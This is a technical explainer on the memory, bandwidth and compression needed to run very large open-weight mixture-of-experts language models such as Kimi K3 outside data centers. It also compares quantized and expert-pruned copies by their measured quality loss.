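# Hardware needed to run frontier-scale AI models outside data centers

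## How much memory and bandwidth a very large model needs

The most capable AI language models run in data centers, and most people use them over the internet. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone may then download and run those models on their own machine. These are called open-weight models. The largest have several hundred billion weights or more and are nearly as capable as the best models of their time. Here, "frontier-scale" refers to these largest models. Whether people can run them at home or in an office affects privacy and how much control a developer or government keeps over a model once its weights are public.

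Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, illustrates what hardware a person needs to run a very large model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Individuals can download it for free. Under the license, only large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

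Running a very large model mainly requires a lot of memory that can be read quickly. The released files take up about 1.6 terabytes (TB), or 1,600 gigabytes (GB), and the machine must hold them in fast memory because it reads from them to generate each token. To generate 20 tokens a second, roughly 15 English words, it has to read between 1.2 and 2.7 TB a second, depending on how its owner stores certain parts of the model. A typical laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory and reads about 0.1 TB a second.

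### Weights, tokens and experts

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. K3 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. To write an answer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from all the text so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of the computation is multiplying numbers that represent the text by the model's weights, layer after layer.

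In a "dense" model, every weight is used for every token. Nearly all the largest open-weight models use a different design, called mixture of experts. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes an expert as a small stack of weight matrices inside one layer, not an agent or a separately trained model. A dense model has one such stack per layer and applies it to every token. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them each have their own pool of 896 experts. In each of those layers, a small router scores all 896 experts for each token and sends the token to the 16 with the highest scores, while two "shared" experts process every token.

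Such a model therefore has both a total and an active parameter count. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters in total, and the machine must store all of them because any expert may be needed for the next token. Its active parameters, the ones used to produce one token, number 104.2 billion, under 4% of the total.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives enough dimensions to work out where those 104 billion active weights are. Each routed expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, about 33 million in total. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the routed experts hold 2.72 trillion weights, about 98% of the model. Each token uses 16 experts per layer, or 48.6 billion weights. The remaining 55.6 billion active weights are in parts that process every token: the attention layers (which relate each token to earlier ones), the shared experts, the output layer and some smaller pieces.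 These parts hold only about 2% of the model's weights but more than half of those used for any given token, and this imbalance has a large effect on speed, as discussed below.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in early November 2026, needs the same amount of storage as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text), and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion total and about 104 billion active parameters.

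### Storage

The space a model takes up follows from the number of its parameters and the number of bits in which each one is stored:

storage in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per parameter, long the usual precision for published models, K3 would need 2.78 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.56 TB, and at 4 bits it would need 1.39 TB. 问舟 (2026) gives the same sizes for K3.1 Pro, rounded to 5.6 TB and 1.4 TB, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, and adds that even the smaller one practically rules out a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

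Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. K3's 4-bit version is the one Moonshot originally released, not a compressed copy of a better model. Moonshot trained it with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward so that the weights could adapt to the coarse format.

The actual download is larger than 1.39 TB. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put it at 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per weight. Part of the extra half bit comes from K3's number format, MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits but adds an 8-bit scale factor for every group of 32 weights, bringing the average to 4.25 bits. The rest comes from parts of the model that don't use MXFP4. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, which goes through the model's configuration file, lists these as attention, the shared experts, the one dense layer, the output layer and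 the parts that process images.

The sum comes out right if those exceptions are at 16 bits. The routed experts, 2.72 trillion weights at 4.25 bits, take 1.45 TB, and the other 57 billion weights at 16 bits take 0.11 TB, for a total of 1.56 TB. As a second check, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, puts the attention weights at about 61 GB for one type of layer and 11 GB for the other. The dimensions in the configuration file give the same sizes at 16 bits.

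Storing weights at lower precision has offset much of the growth in model size. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its files at 958.52 GB, or nearly 8 bits per weight. K3 has almost 2.8 times as many parameters but takes up only 1.6 times as much space. Moonshot had already switched to 4-bit weights in November 2025, with a version of K2 that Willison (2025) described in *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Developers cannot repeat this saving many times, since only four bits per weight are left to cut.

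### The KV cache

Weights are the largest item in memory but not the only one:

total memory = weights + KV cache + working space

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill it reads the prompt, many tokens at a time, and in decode it writes the answer, one token at a time. In both stages, the attention layers compare each token with the tokens before it, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing these for the whole text at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. In an ordinary design, this cache grows with every token of the conversation.

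The ordinary design would take too much memory in a model as large as K3. K3 has 96 attention heads (parallel copies of the comparison, each with its own keys and values), and codepointer calculates that they would need 49,152 bytes per token for a single layer. Over 93 layers, that is 4.6 million bytes per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens, or about a dozen pages, would then take 37 GB, and one that filled K3's whole window of 1,048,576 tokens would take 4.8 TB, three times as much as the weights.

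K3 avoids this in two ways. In 24 of its layers, it compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list, which reduces memory use to 1,152 bytes per token per layer. The other 69 layers use a method Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, in which each head keeps one matrix of fixed size instead of a list of past tokens. For each new token, the head fades part of what the matrix holds, corrects what the token's key would retrieve and adds the token's contribution. This method loses details from far back, so Moonshot kept the 24 layers of fuller attention.

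K3's cache therefore takes 27,648 bytes per token plus a fixed amount of about 232 million bytes. That is 0.45 GB at 8,000 tokens and 29 GB at the full million, which is less than 2% of the size of the weights. These figures assume 16-bit numbers throughout. The fixed part nearly doubles if the software stores it at 32 bits, as SGLang appears to do, judging by the sizes LMSYS reports. For one user, the length of the conversation hardly affects whether K3 fits in memory. But each additional user needs a separate cache, so length matters more on a server with hundreds of users.

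K3's cache figures may not apply exactly to K3.1 Pro, though there is no reason to expect a larger cache. According to 问舟, Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse ones, which use only part of the earlier text, to reduce the resources that long contexts need.

Working space is the memory the software uses for intermediate results. For a single user it is usually measured in gigabytes, and the amount varies a lot between programs.

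### Bandwidth and the speed of writing

A machine with enough memory can run the model. How fast it writes depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read from memory in a second. In decode with one user, the processor fetches each active weight from memory, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and has to fetch it again for the next token, because the small, fast memory on the chip itself cannot hold more than a sliver of the model. The arithmetic is trivial next to the fetching. Hence a ceiling:

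highest tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

With the released files, K3 reads about 137 GB of weights per token, so 20 tokens a second need about 2.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Of the 104.2 billion weights active for each token, 48.6 billion are expert weights stored at 4.25 bits (26 GB), and the other 55.6 billion are stored at 16 bits (111 GB). Using the model's average precision of 4.5 bits for all active weights would give only 58.6 GB per token, or about 1.2 TB/s at the same speed. That estimate is too low because the average mostly reflects the routed experts, which make up nearly all of the model, while most of the weights used for one token are stored at 16 bits. A machine with 1.2 TB/s would generate fewer than 9 tokens a second.

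An owner can narrow that gap by compressing the parts of the model that every token uses. *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*, a version made with a tool from the chip company AMD, stores attention at 8 bits. That halves attention's 72 GB and reduces the data read per token to roughly 101 GB, so generating 20 tokens a second takes about 2 TB/s. The download shrinks by barely 2%, but the maximum speed rises by more than a third. Compressing every part of the model to about 4.5 bits would reduce the data read per token to the 58.6 GB in the simple calculation. This would presumably reduce quality, since Moonshot chose not to compress those parts.

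Even 137 GB is less than a tenth of K3's 1.56 TB. A dense model with the same file size would require reading all 1.56 TB for each token, so generating 20 tokens a second would take 31 TB/s of bandwidth, far beyond any desktop machine. Mixture of experts makes it conceivable to run a model this large outside a data center because it requires a very large memory of only moderate speed. Some desktop computers and server processors have roughly that, while graphics cards tend to have smaller, much faster memory.

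Real systems can run well below the ceiling the formula gives. LMSYS published a step-by-step record of K3 generating text for a single user on data-center GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing). The first working version produced 44.3 tokens a second, and fifteen rounds of software changes raised that to 112.5. At 137 GB of weights per token, the faster version read about 15 TB a second across all the GPUs. LMSYS attributed the remaining limit to the number of small operations per token and the delays between them. The largest group of gains, 27.6 tokens a second, came from faster communication between GPUs. Anyone who links several desktop computers to get enough memory will face the same delays over slower connections.

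Speculative decoding can partly get around the ceiling by producing several tokens from one pass over the weights. A small, fast draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it would have generated itself, so the output does not change. With a draft model trained for K3, LMSYS reached about 423 tokens a second for a single user.

A desktop is unlikely to get the same speedup. On LMSYS's GPUs, checking extra tokens took almost no extra time because reading weights was not the bottleneck. On a machine limited by reading weights, the extra tokens can slow each pass, because each of the eight tokens may go to different experts. In the worst case, the pass reads eight sets of routed experts, totaling 207 GB, plus 111 GB of weights shared by all eight tokens. LMSYS found that about 2.7 tokens per pass were accepted on a chat workload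 and about 5 on mathematics problems. At those rates, the machine would read 118 GB per accepted token for chat, not much less than the 137 GB needed without a draft model, and 64 GB for mathematics, which would more than double the speed. These figures exclude the draft model's own weights.

Speculative decoding also needs working space. K3's fixed-size matrices change with every token, so the software must be able to restore their earlier values when the large model rejects a guess. Saving a full copy after each guess takes about 3.5 GB per user, based on LMSYS's per-head figures. SGLang instead saves only the inputs and replays the accepted ones, which takes about 0.1 GB.

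Moonshot's recommendation to run K3 on 64 or more accelerators (AI chips) is for companies that serve many people at once. In a data center, one pass over the weights produces a token for every user in the batch, so users share the work of reading the weights, and a larger group of chips makes this sharing more efficient. LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens a second per GPU for a system set up this way. At home, each pass serves only one user, which is inefficient but does not raise the minimum hardware needed.

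During prefill, the bottleneck is instead the processor's computing speed, because the model processes many prompt tokens together and each weight it loads serves all of them. A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter for each token, or about 208 billion operations per token here. An 8,000-token prompt therefore needs 1.7 quadrillion operations, and a machine that sustains 50 trillion a second would take over half a minute to produce the first word of the answer. Prefill also loses most of the advantage of mixture of experts. If the router spreads its choices evenly, a block of 500 tokens will use practically every expert in every layer, so the machine has to read all 1.56 TB of weights for each block, which takes noticeably longer if some of them are stored on a disk.

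A speed in tokens per second therefore means little without the lengths of the prompt and the answer. K3 also always writes out its reasoning before it replies, which adds to the wait. At 20 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take more than eight minutes.

### Other open-weight models

K3 and K3.1 Pro are at the top of the range, and most large open-weight models need much less memory and bandwidth. The other Kimi models, including the one in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5*, have about 1 trillion parameters. *MiMo V2.5 Pro* describes two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, one of similar size and one smaller. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters that South Korea's government sponsored. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, is old but useful for comparison because several of the best-documented home setups ran models of its design. The table shows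 the storage each model needs and the data it reads per token, using 4.5 bits per weight for every model. The last column shows the bandwidth needed for 20 tokens a second.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Storage at 4.5 bits | Read per token at 4.5 bits | Bandwidth for 20 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 59 GB | 1.2 TB/s |
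| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 574 GB | 24 GB | 0.47 TB/s |
| Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 563 GB | 18 GB | 0.36 TB/s |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 387 GB | 19 GB | 0.37 TB/s |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 377 GB | 21 GB | 0.42 TB/s |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 211 GB | 13 GB | 0.26 TB/s |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 310 billion | 15 billion | 174 GB | 8 GB | 0.17 TB/s |

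The calculated storage is close to the actual download size only where the developer released 4-bit weights, as with K3. The original K2 is 958.52 GB, much larger than the figure in its row, so a user would have to find or make a smaller version. The two right-hand columns are low estimates because developers and hobbyists often keep the always-used parts at higher precision, as in K3.

Moving from the trillion-parameter models to K3 increases bandwidth needs more than memory needs, because K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2.5 but more than three times as many active parameters. Smaller models can also perform well. *K2-Horizon (2026)* reports that its 375-billion-parameter model was the best or second-best open-weight model on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks with tools when it came out, though it was well behind on expert-level science. That model takes up less than a seventh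 of the space K3 does.

### Closed models and larger ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the number of parameters in their leading closed models, so outsiders cannot place them in the table. Outsiders estimate size mainly from test scores, prices and speed, but K3.1 Pro is a good reason to distrust all three, because it is known to be the same size as K3. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) puts its score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis at about 55, against about 44 for K3, and its price at about a third less. Moonshot also sells a "Highspeed" version that runs two to three times as fast. Someone who knew only those numbers might well have thought K3, K3.1 Pro and the fast version were three different sizes. Test scores are also a poor guide to size when comparing models from different companies. K2-Horizon beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one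 test of tool use, but that is very little evidence of how large GPT-5.6 is.

The formulas can still be used to calculate what a given size would require. Such estimates are also relevant to open models, as 虎嗅网 reports that Moonshot plans to increase the number of parameters again in its next flagship. A model of 5 trillion parameters would take 10 TB at 16 bits, 2.5 TB at 4 bits, and 2.8 TB at K3's average of 4.5 bits. A model of 10 trillion would take twice as much in each case. At 4.5 bits, its files would come to 5.6 TB, as much as K3 would occupy at 16 bits.

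Bandwidth is harder to predict because it depends on how many parameters the designers make active for each token. If they kept K3's proportions, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have about 375 billion active parameters. At 4.5 bits per parameter, it would read 211 GB per token and need 4.2 TB/s to generate 20 tokens a second. With K3's mixture of precisions, it would read nearly 500 GB per token and need almost 10 TB/s. If the designers instead added experts without increasing the number used per token, the active parameters could stay near 104 billion, and the model would generate text about as fast as K3 on any machine with enough memory to hold it.

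## What is lost when weights are stored at four bits or fewer

Volunteers and small companies have shrunk Kimi K3 from its 1.56 TB release by quantization and by pruning, which deletes some of the experts. One of the smallest copies, mlx-community's *Kimi-K3 MLX*, takes up 181 GB. Running K3 at 4 bits causes no additional loss, because Moonshot trained it to run at that precision. At about 2.5 bits, its top-ranked next token still matches the original's nine times in ten. The worst damage comes from deleting most of the experts, which has left some copies unable to write Chinese or finish a simple factual sentence.

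### How rounding works

Software quantizes a block of weights by picking one scale for the block, dividing every weight by it and rounding each result to the nearest value the format can store. It keeps only the rounded values and the scale, and multiplies each value by the scale when the model runs. K3's format, MXFP4, can store plus or minus 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. According to *QATFactory* (2026), each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale that is always a power of two.

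The table shows the steps for six made-up weights. The largest in magnitude is −0.60. The usual rule is to take the largest power of two no greater than 0.60, which is 0.5, and divide it by 4, giving a scale of 0.125.

| Weight | Divided by 0.125 | Stored value | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| −0.05 | −0.40 | −0.5 | −0.0625 | −0.0125 |
| 0.32 | 2.56 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.055 |
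| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| −0.21 | −1.68 | −1.5 | −0.1875 | 0.0225 |
| −0.60 | −4.80 | −4 | −0.5 | 0.10 |

The typical error (the root mean square) is 17% of the typical weight. Two bits allow only four values. If these are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, then weights of 0.11, 0.32 and 0.02 are all rounded to 0.2, and the error rises to 39%.

The shared scale brings MXFP4's average to 4.25 bits per weight (136 bits for every 32 weights). Smaller blocks would reduce the error, because one unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for the whole block. If the −0.60 in the table were −2.4, the scale would be 0.5 and three of the six weights would round to zero. But smaller blocks need more scales. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has one for every 16 weights, so it needs about 4.5 bits per weight.

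### Why K3 loses nothing at four bits

The simplest way to quantize a model is to round its weights after training, as in the table. Moonshot AI instead trained K3 with rounded expert weights, a method called quantization-aware training. According to its technical report, it did this in both stages of post-training: learning from example answers and reinforcement learning.

*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a small unrelated model, describes the usual technique. The software computes the model's output with rounded weights, then calculates how to improve the weights as if they had not been rounded. This is necessary because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so an exact calculation would show no benefit from any change. The software adds the changes to a more precise copy of the weights, where they build up until a weight rounds to the next storable value. After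 many steps, the model has weights that work well when rounded.

K3 therefore loses nothing further at 4 bits, as long as the software keeps the same values and scales. In the table's example, rounding the restored weights again by the same rule gives the same numbers. In *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally*, Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, offers a 4-bit copy that keeps these values and scales. The copy's label, "Q8", wrongly suggests that the weights take 8 bits.

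Switching to a different 4-bit format can introduce new errors. Suppose the new format scales each block so that its largest weight is stored as 6. The restored block above would then have a scale of about 0.083, and a weight of 0.375 would become 0.333. *Kimi-K3 NVFP4A16*, a conversion to NVIDIA's format, reports an error of about 6% in the one expert its maker checked.

Errors of this size seem to matter little for actual tasks. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026) compares the original model with NVIDIA's own conversion, which also reduces attention to 8 bits. None of the six test scores changed by as much as one point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.2% to 92.8%, a difference of less than one question. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it rose from 74.4% to 74.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the model works through long tasks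 on a command line and any buildup of small errors should show, it went from 80.3% to 80.2%.

*Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* reports a similar result for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. The model's 4-bit release was re-rounded to MXFP4, and the numbers passing between layers were also rounded to 4 bits. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions, fell from 89.62% to 89.05%, or roughly 80 fewer correct answers.

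The test setup can change a score more than either conversion does. Moonshot reports 88.3% for K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 using its own agent software, eight points more than NVIDIA measured for the same weights. A converted model's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also ran the original with the same setup.

### Below four bits

Moonshot didn't train K3 for fewer than 4 bits, so each further reduction adds error. Unsloth measured the effect by giving the original and its compressed copies the same text and comparing their predictions at each token. Its stated margins of error imply a test of about 146,000 tokens.

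| Size of K3 copy | Average bits per weight | Same first choice as the original | Divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB | 4.5 | identical copy | 0 | 1.46 |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% | 0.48 | 2.36 |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 0.56 | 2.58 |

The divergence column gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares all the probabilities the two models give and is zero when they are identical. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the real text, and a value of 2 is as good as guessing between two equally likely tokens. These perplexities mean that the original typically gives the right token a probability of 69%, the 861 GB copy 58% and the 594 GB copy 39%. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes an 817 GB copy, which would fall between the second and third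 rows.

An independent test supports the order of these results. In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, the volunteer qtum measured a perplexity of 1.35 for the lossless copy and 1.88 for Unsloth's 594 GB copy, using 12 passages of 512 tokens from Wikipedia articles. These values aren't comparable with the earlier ones because perplexity depends heavily on the text. K3 probably saw those articles in training, which would explain the lossless copy's low perplexity.

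The format that Unsloth and qtum use for most experts stores weights in groups of eight, which lets it use less than 2 bits per weight even though each weight can be positive, negative or zero. For each group, the software records which of 2,048 fixed patterns is closest to the eight weights. This takes 11 bits, and with the scales the format averages 1.56 bits per weight.

qtum tried a cruder format that keeps only the sign of each weight and a common scale for every 128 weights, at 1.125 bits per weight. Perplexity rose to about 500,000, which is worse than the 163,840 that guessing uniformly at random among K3's 163,840 tokens would give.

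The better copies store different weights at different precisions. In qtum's version, the router stays at 32 bits because an error there sends tokens to the wrong experts. The shared experts get about 5 bits because every token uses them, attention gets about 4, and only the routed experts go down to 1.56. Since the routed experts make up 98% of K3's weights, the extra precision elsewhere takes up little space. Unsloth applied the same idea to DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and later to Kimi K2.5. Its smallest K2.5 copy fits a trillion parameters into 240 GB, down from about 600 GB, but Unsloth recommends a 375 GB copy as the better balance of size and quality.

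spicyneuron, in *Kimi-K2.5-MLX-2.8bit*, shows how much the choice of layers matters. A version averaging 2.8 bits, with the routers, attention and output layer at higher precision, had a perplexity of 3.70, against 3.80 for a 3-bit version that took up 80 GB more. A 2.5-bit version came out at 3.78, too close to the 3-bit one to tell them apart. spicyneuron didn't test the original, so these numbers rank the copies without showing how much all of them lost.

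Calibration also affects how much quality is lost. Before rounding, the software can run sample text through the model, record which weights most influence the result and round those more carefully. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 54.6 for another volunteer's 619 GB copy of K3, twenty-one times that of its own smaller copy, and attributes the difference to poor calibration and a poor choice of layers. Unsloth is judging a competitor's work, but qtum's measurements confirm that Unsloth's copy works.

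QuantTrio made *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* without using sample text. It stores the experts in the early layers at 3 bits, those in most later layers at 2 and those in the last layer at 4. The measured error in the weights was 4% at 4 bits, 18% at 3 and 45% at 2. The 4-bit figure is unusually low, probably because K3's weights had already been rounded to a few values per block, which a flexible 4-bit format can nearly reproduce. QuantTrio did not test the model on tasks, and there is no simple way to predict from the weight error how often the model will answer wrongly.

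### Why some experts suffer more than others

*Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the harm rounding does to an expert depends on how its weights are spread and how much the router relies on it for a given token. Experts with a few extreme weights had larger rounding errors, for the reason the −2.4 example illustrates. In Mixtral-8×7B, an older model that uses two of eight experts per token, the higher-scoring expert had an average router score of 0.41 to 0.48 and the other 0.17 to 0.20, so an error in the higher-scoring expert does more damage.

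One remedy is to store a small correction beside each 2-bit or 3-bit expert. The difference between the original and rounded weights is a large matrix, so the correction approximates it with the product of two thin ones, which take up little space. Experts with more extreme weights get larger corrections. When the model runs, it loads corrections only for the experts with the highest router scores.

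One study tested three models on seven sets of common-sense and mathematics questions, plus MMLU. Rounding every expert to 2 bits with a standard method cut Mixtral-8×7B's average accuracy from 70% to 34%. Random guessing would get about 35% on the seven sets, so the model had lost nearly all the ability the tests measure. A better rounding method did less damage, and adding corrections for the rounding error raised accuracy by about 8 more points at 2 bits. At 3 bits the corrections added only 0.45 points, presumably because there was much less error to correct.

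On MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, Mixtral-8×7B scored 47.5% with only the top expert corrected and 25.3% with only the second expert corrected. The corrections helped less on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which uses six of 64 experts per token and spreads its router scores more evenly, adding only about 2 points at 2 bits. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, so it may behave more like the DeepSeek model, though Liu and colleagues tested nothing of that size.

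These models collapse at 2 bits, but K3 clearly still works at an average of 2.5 bits, so results from one model don't carry over to another. K3 is much larger, its makers chose the precision of each part separately, and they used newer formats. Nobody has tested which of these differences helps most.

### Long answers and long tasks

Most tests of copies stored below 4 bits check one token at a time against a fixed text, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones, as it can in normal use. If the 594 GB copy agrees with the original on the top-ranked token 79% of the time, it would rank a different token first about 2,100 times over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Many of those differences are harmless, since there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence and K3 normally picks partly at random, but some could send a long calculation or a program in the wrong direction.

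Only long tasks can show how often that happens, and few people have run them on K3 below 4 bits. Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* compared its compressed copy with the original and two closed models on a single prompt, which asked for an animation of an aquarium that cracks and bursts. The test demonstrates that the copy can write a program, but one prompt can't show how often the copy fails where the original would succeed.

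### Deleting experts

Quantization alone can also fail to make a model small enough. qtum calculated that K3 could not be rounded enough to fit into the 512 GiB (550 GB) of memory in a "512 GB" computer and still be usable. Getting it below that size required removing parameters.

The usual method for removing experts is REAP, which the chip company Cerebras developed. It runs sample text through the model and scores each expert by multiplying the router's weight for it by the size of its output, then averaging over the tokens the expert receives. REAP removes the lowest-scoring experts, and the router chooses among the rest. Another option is to merge similar experts, but *REAP the Experts* (2025) argues that merging is worse because the router can no longer adjust the merged experts separately for each token.

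Removing a few experts seems to do little harm. Cerebras' *Qwen3-Coder-REAP-25B-A3B* reports results for a 30-billion-parameter coding model with about 20% of its experts removed. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, stayed at 35.2%. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, its score rose from 92.1% to 94.5%, a gain of four problems that is probably luck. K3 also has experts it seldom uses. In one layer, qtum found that the busiest expert received 57,948 tokens of the sample text and the least busy received 52. Deleting 64 of the 896 experts in each layer shrank K3 to 540 GB and raised perplexity from 1.92 to 1.96, well within the margin of error. But the test was small, and qtum had drawn part of the sample text from the same Wikipedia collection as the test text, which may have improved the result.

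Removing half of a model's experts causes clear losses on some tasks. kwanhee's *Kimi-K2.5-REAP50-INT4-W4A16* removes 192 of the 384 experts in each layer of Kimi K2.5 and leaves the others unchanged, so any change in scores must come from the pruning. The average over six general tests fell only from 82.4% to 80.8%, and the score on a test of 500 mathematics problems rose slightly. But the score on GPQA Diamond, which needs specialist scientific knowledge, fell from 89.5% to 78.8%, or about 21 questions out of 198. Cerebras' *Kimi-Linear-REAP-35B-A3B-Instruct* likewise reports a larger drop on a test that relies on remembered facts than on one where the answers are in the supplied text.

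Long answers can have problems that don't show up in these scores. FriendliAI's *Kimi K2.6 519B NVFP4*, another model with half its experts removed, does well on short answers, but its long answers tend to start coherently and then repeat endlessly.

A pruned model's remaining abilities depend on the sample text used to choose which experts to keep. vLLM's *REAP expert pruning* warns that pruning may remove experts for topics missing from the sample because they look useless. runrunway's *Kimi-K3-REAP-224experts* had this problem after keeping a quarter of K3's experts, chosen using text that was over 99% English. When asked for a short story in Chinese, the model wrote a heading and then one character about 2,400 times, though its reasoning in English stayed coherent. Even in English, it sometimes damaged a program further while trying to repair it.

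The most demanding test of a pruned K3 is in hellohazime's *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF*. After removing 256 experts per layer from Unsloth's 594 GB copy, which reduced it to 441 GB, hellohazime connected it to Moonshot's coding agent and gave it eight jobs from SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming work. The agent's instructions alone took about 24,000 tokens, and the longest job lasted 68 minutes. The model solved all three jobs that a 2-bit copy of the smaller Kimi K2.7 had solved, and two of the five that K2.7 had failed. That is encouraging for a model stored in so few bits, but the full test has 198 jobs, and hellohazime didn't run the original K3 on these eight.

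hellohazime also sent an identical request to copies that kept 242 to 326 experts, mostly at 4 bits. These fell into repetition or did worse, while the 640-expert copy at about 1.6 bits answered properly. By the storage formula, 242 experts at 4 bits come to roughly 450 GB, close to the size of hellohazime's version. For the same memory, then, it may be better to keep more experts at lower precision, though one request is thin evidence for a general rule.

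Long prompts are less of a problem than long answers, at least for simple retrieval. In *Kimi-K3-REAP55-GGUF*, prometheusAIR kept 400 experts per layer at about 2 bits, for a total of 343 GB. The model found a planted fact in all 15 trials, with texts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. However, a model with a failure rate as high as one in six could still pass all 15 by luck, and finding a sentence is much easier than reasoning about a long document.

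### The 181 GB version

mlx-community went further than any of these and combined both methods. Its version keeps 160 of 896 experts per layer, stored at 2 bits, so that it fits on an Apple computer with 192 GB of memory. The remaining experts hold about 486 billion weights, which take up 137 GB including their scales. The parts every token uses hold another 57 billion at 6 to 8 bits, or about 45 GB. Only a fifth of K3's parameters are left, but each token still passes through 16 experts per layer.

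mlx-community describes the result as a model for code with degraded factual recall, and warns people not to treat it as a general-purpose K3. It tested three prompts, each with an answer of 40 tokens. Given the first line of a function that merges overlapping intervals, the model continued it correctly. Given "The capital of France is", it repeated the phrase over and over. A Chinese sentence about machine learning began sensibly and then also started to loop.

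mlx-community's explanation is that too many experts are missing. On a sample of 32,000 tokens, the 160 remaining experts covered 51.7% of the original router's choices, or about 8 of the 16 experts each token needed. Experts picked at random would have covered 17.9%, and the best possible selection 54.3%, so a better selection could hardly help. The router has to fill the other places with experts it would not have chosen, and it can't simply lower their weights, because the 16 weights always add up to one. Using fewer experts per token didn't fix the France prompt and made the Chinese output worse.

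mlx-community estimates that full ability would need about 376 experts and 366 GB. That estimate assumes that covering 77% of the router's choices is enough, which it didn't test. prometheusAIR's 400 experts and kwanhee's results suggest that a model can work well at about that level and still lose a good deal of knowledge.

Three prompts are too few to support the claim that the model keeps its coding ability but loses facts. Merging intervals is a common textbook exercise, so a correct start is weak evidence of how the model would handle harder programs. The France prompt is also an imperfect test of memory, because mlx-community had the model always pick its most likely token, which makes repetition more common, and K3 normally reasons before it answers. Running the original model on the same prompts would have helped separate these effects. The warning is still believable because it is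 consistent with the larger losses on knowledge tests after much milder pruning.

### When a shrunken model is still the original

NVIDIA's conversion of K3 changed some weights but scored within a point of the original on six varied tests. Requiring exactly the same weights for a copy to count as K3 seems too strict in this case, and for most purposes, someone using the conversion is using K3.

The 861 GB copy keeps every expert and usually makes the same predictions as the original, so "K3 with some loss" is a fair description, but nobody can say how large the loss is without task scores. Copies near 1.7 bits differ more from the original. Their results can show that K3 runs on a certain machine, but Moonshot's published scores for K3 don't apply to them.

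Heavily pruned versions of K3 are better thought of as different models made from its parts. One maker, runrunway, says the quarter-size version "is not Kimi K3" and puts the same warning on *Kimi-K3-REAP-448experts*, which keeps half the experts. A claim that K3 runs in 181 GB is misleading for the same reason.

For the owner of a particular machine, a more useful comparison is with the best smaller model that fits in the same memory. A 192 GB computer could also hold MiMo-V2.5 at about 4.5 bits per weight, with all its experts. mlx-community did not benchmark its 181 GB version, so there is no evidence that it would do better. hellohazime's 441 GB version has at least solved two programming jobs that a compressed K2.7 could not.

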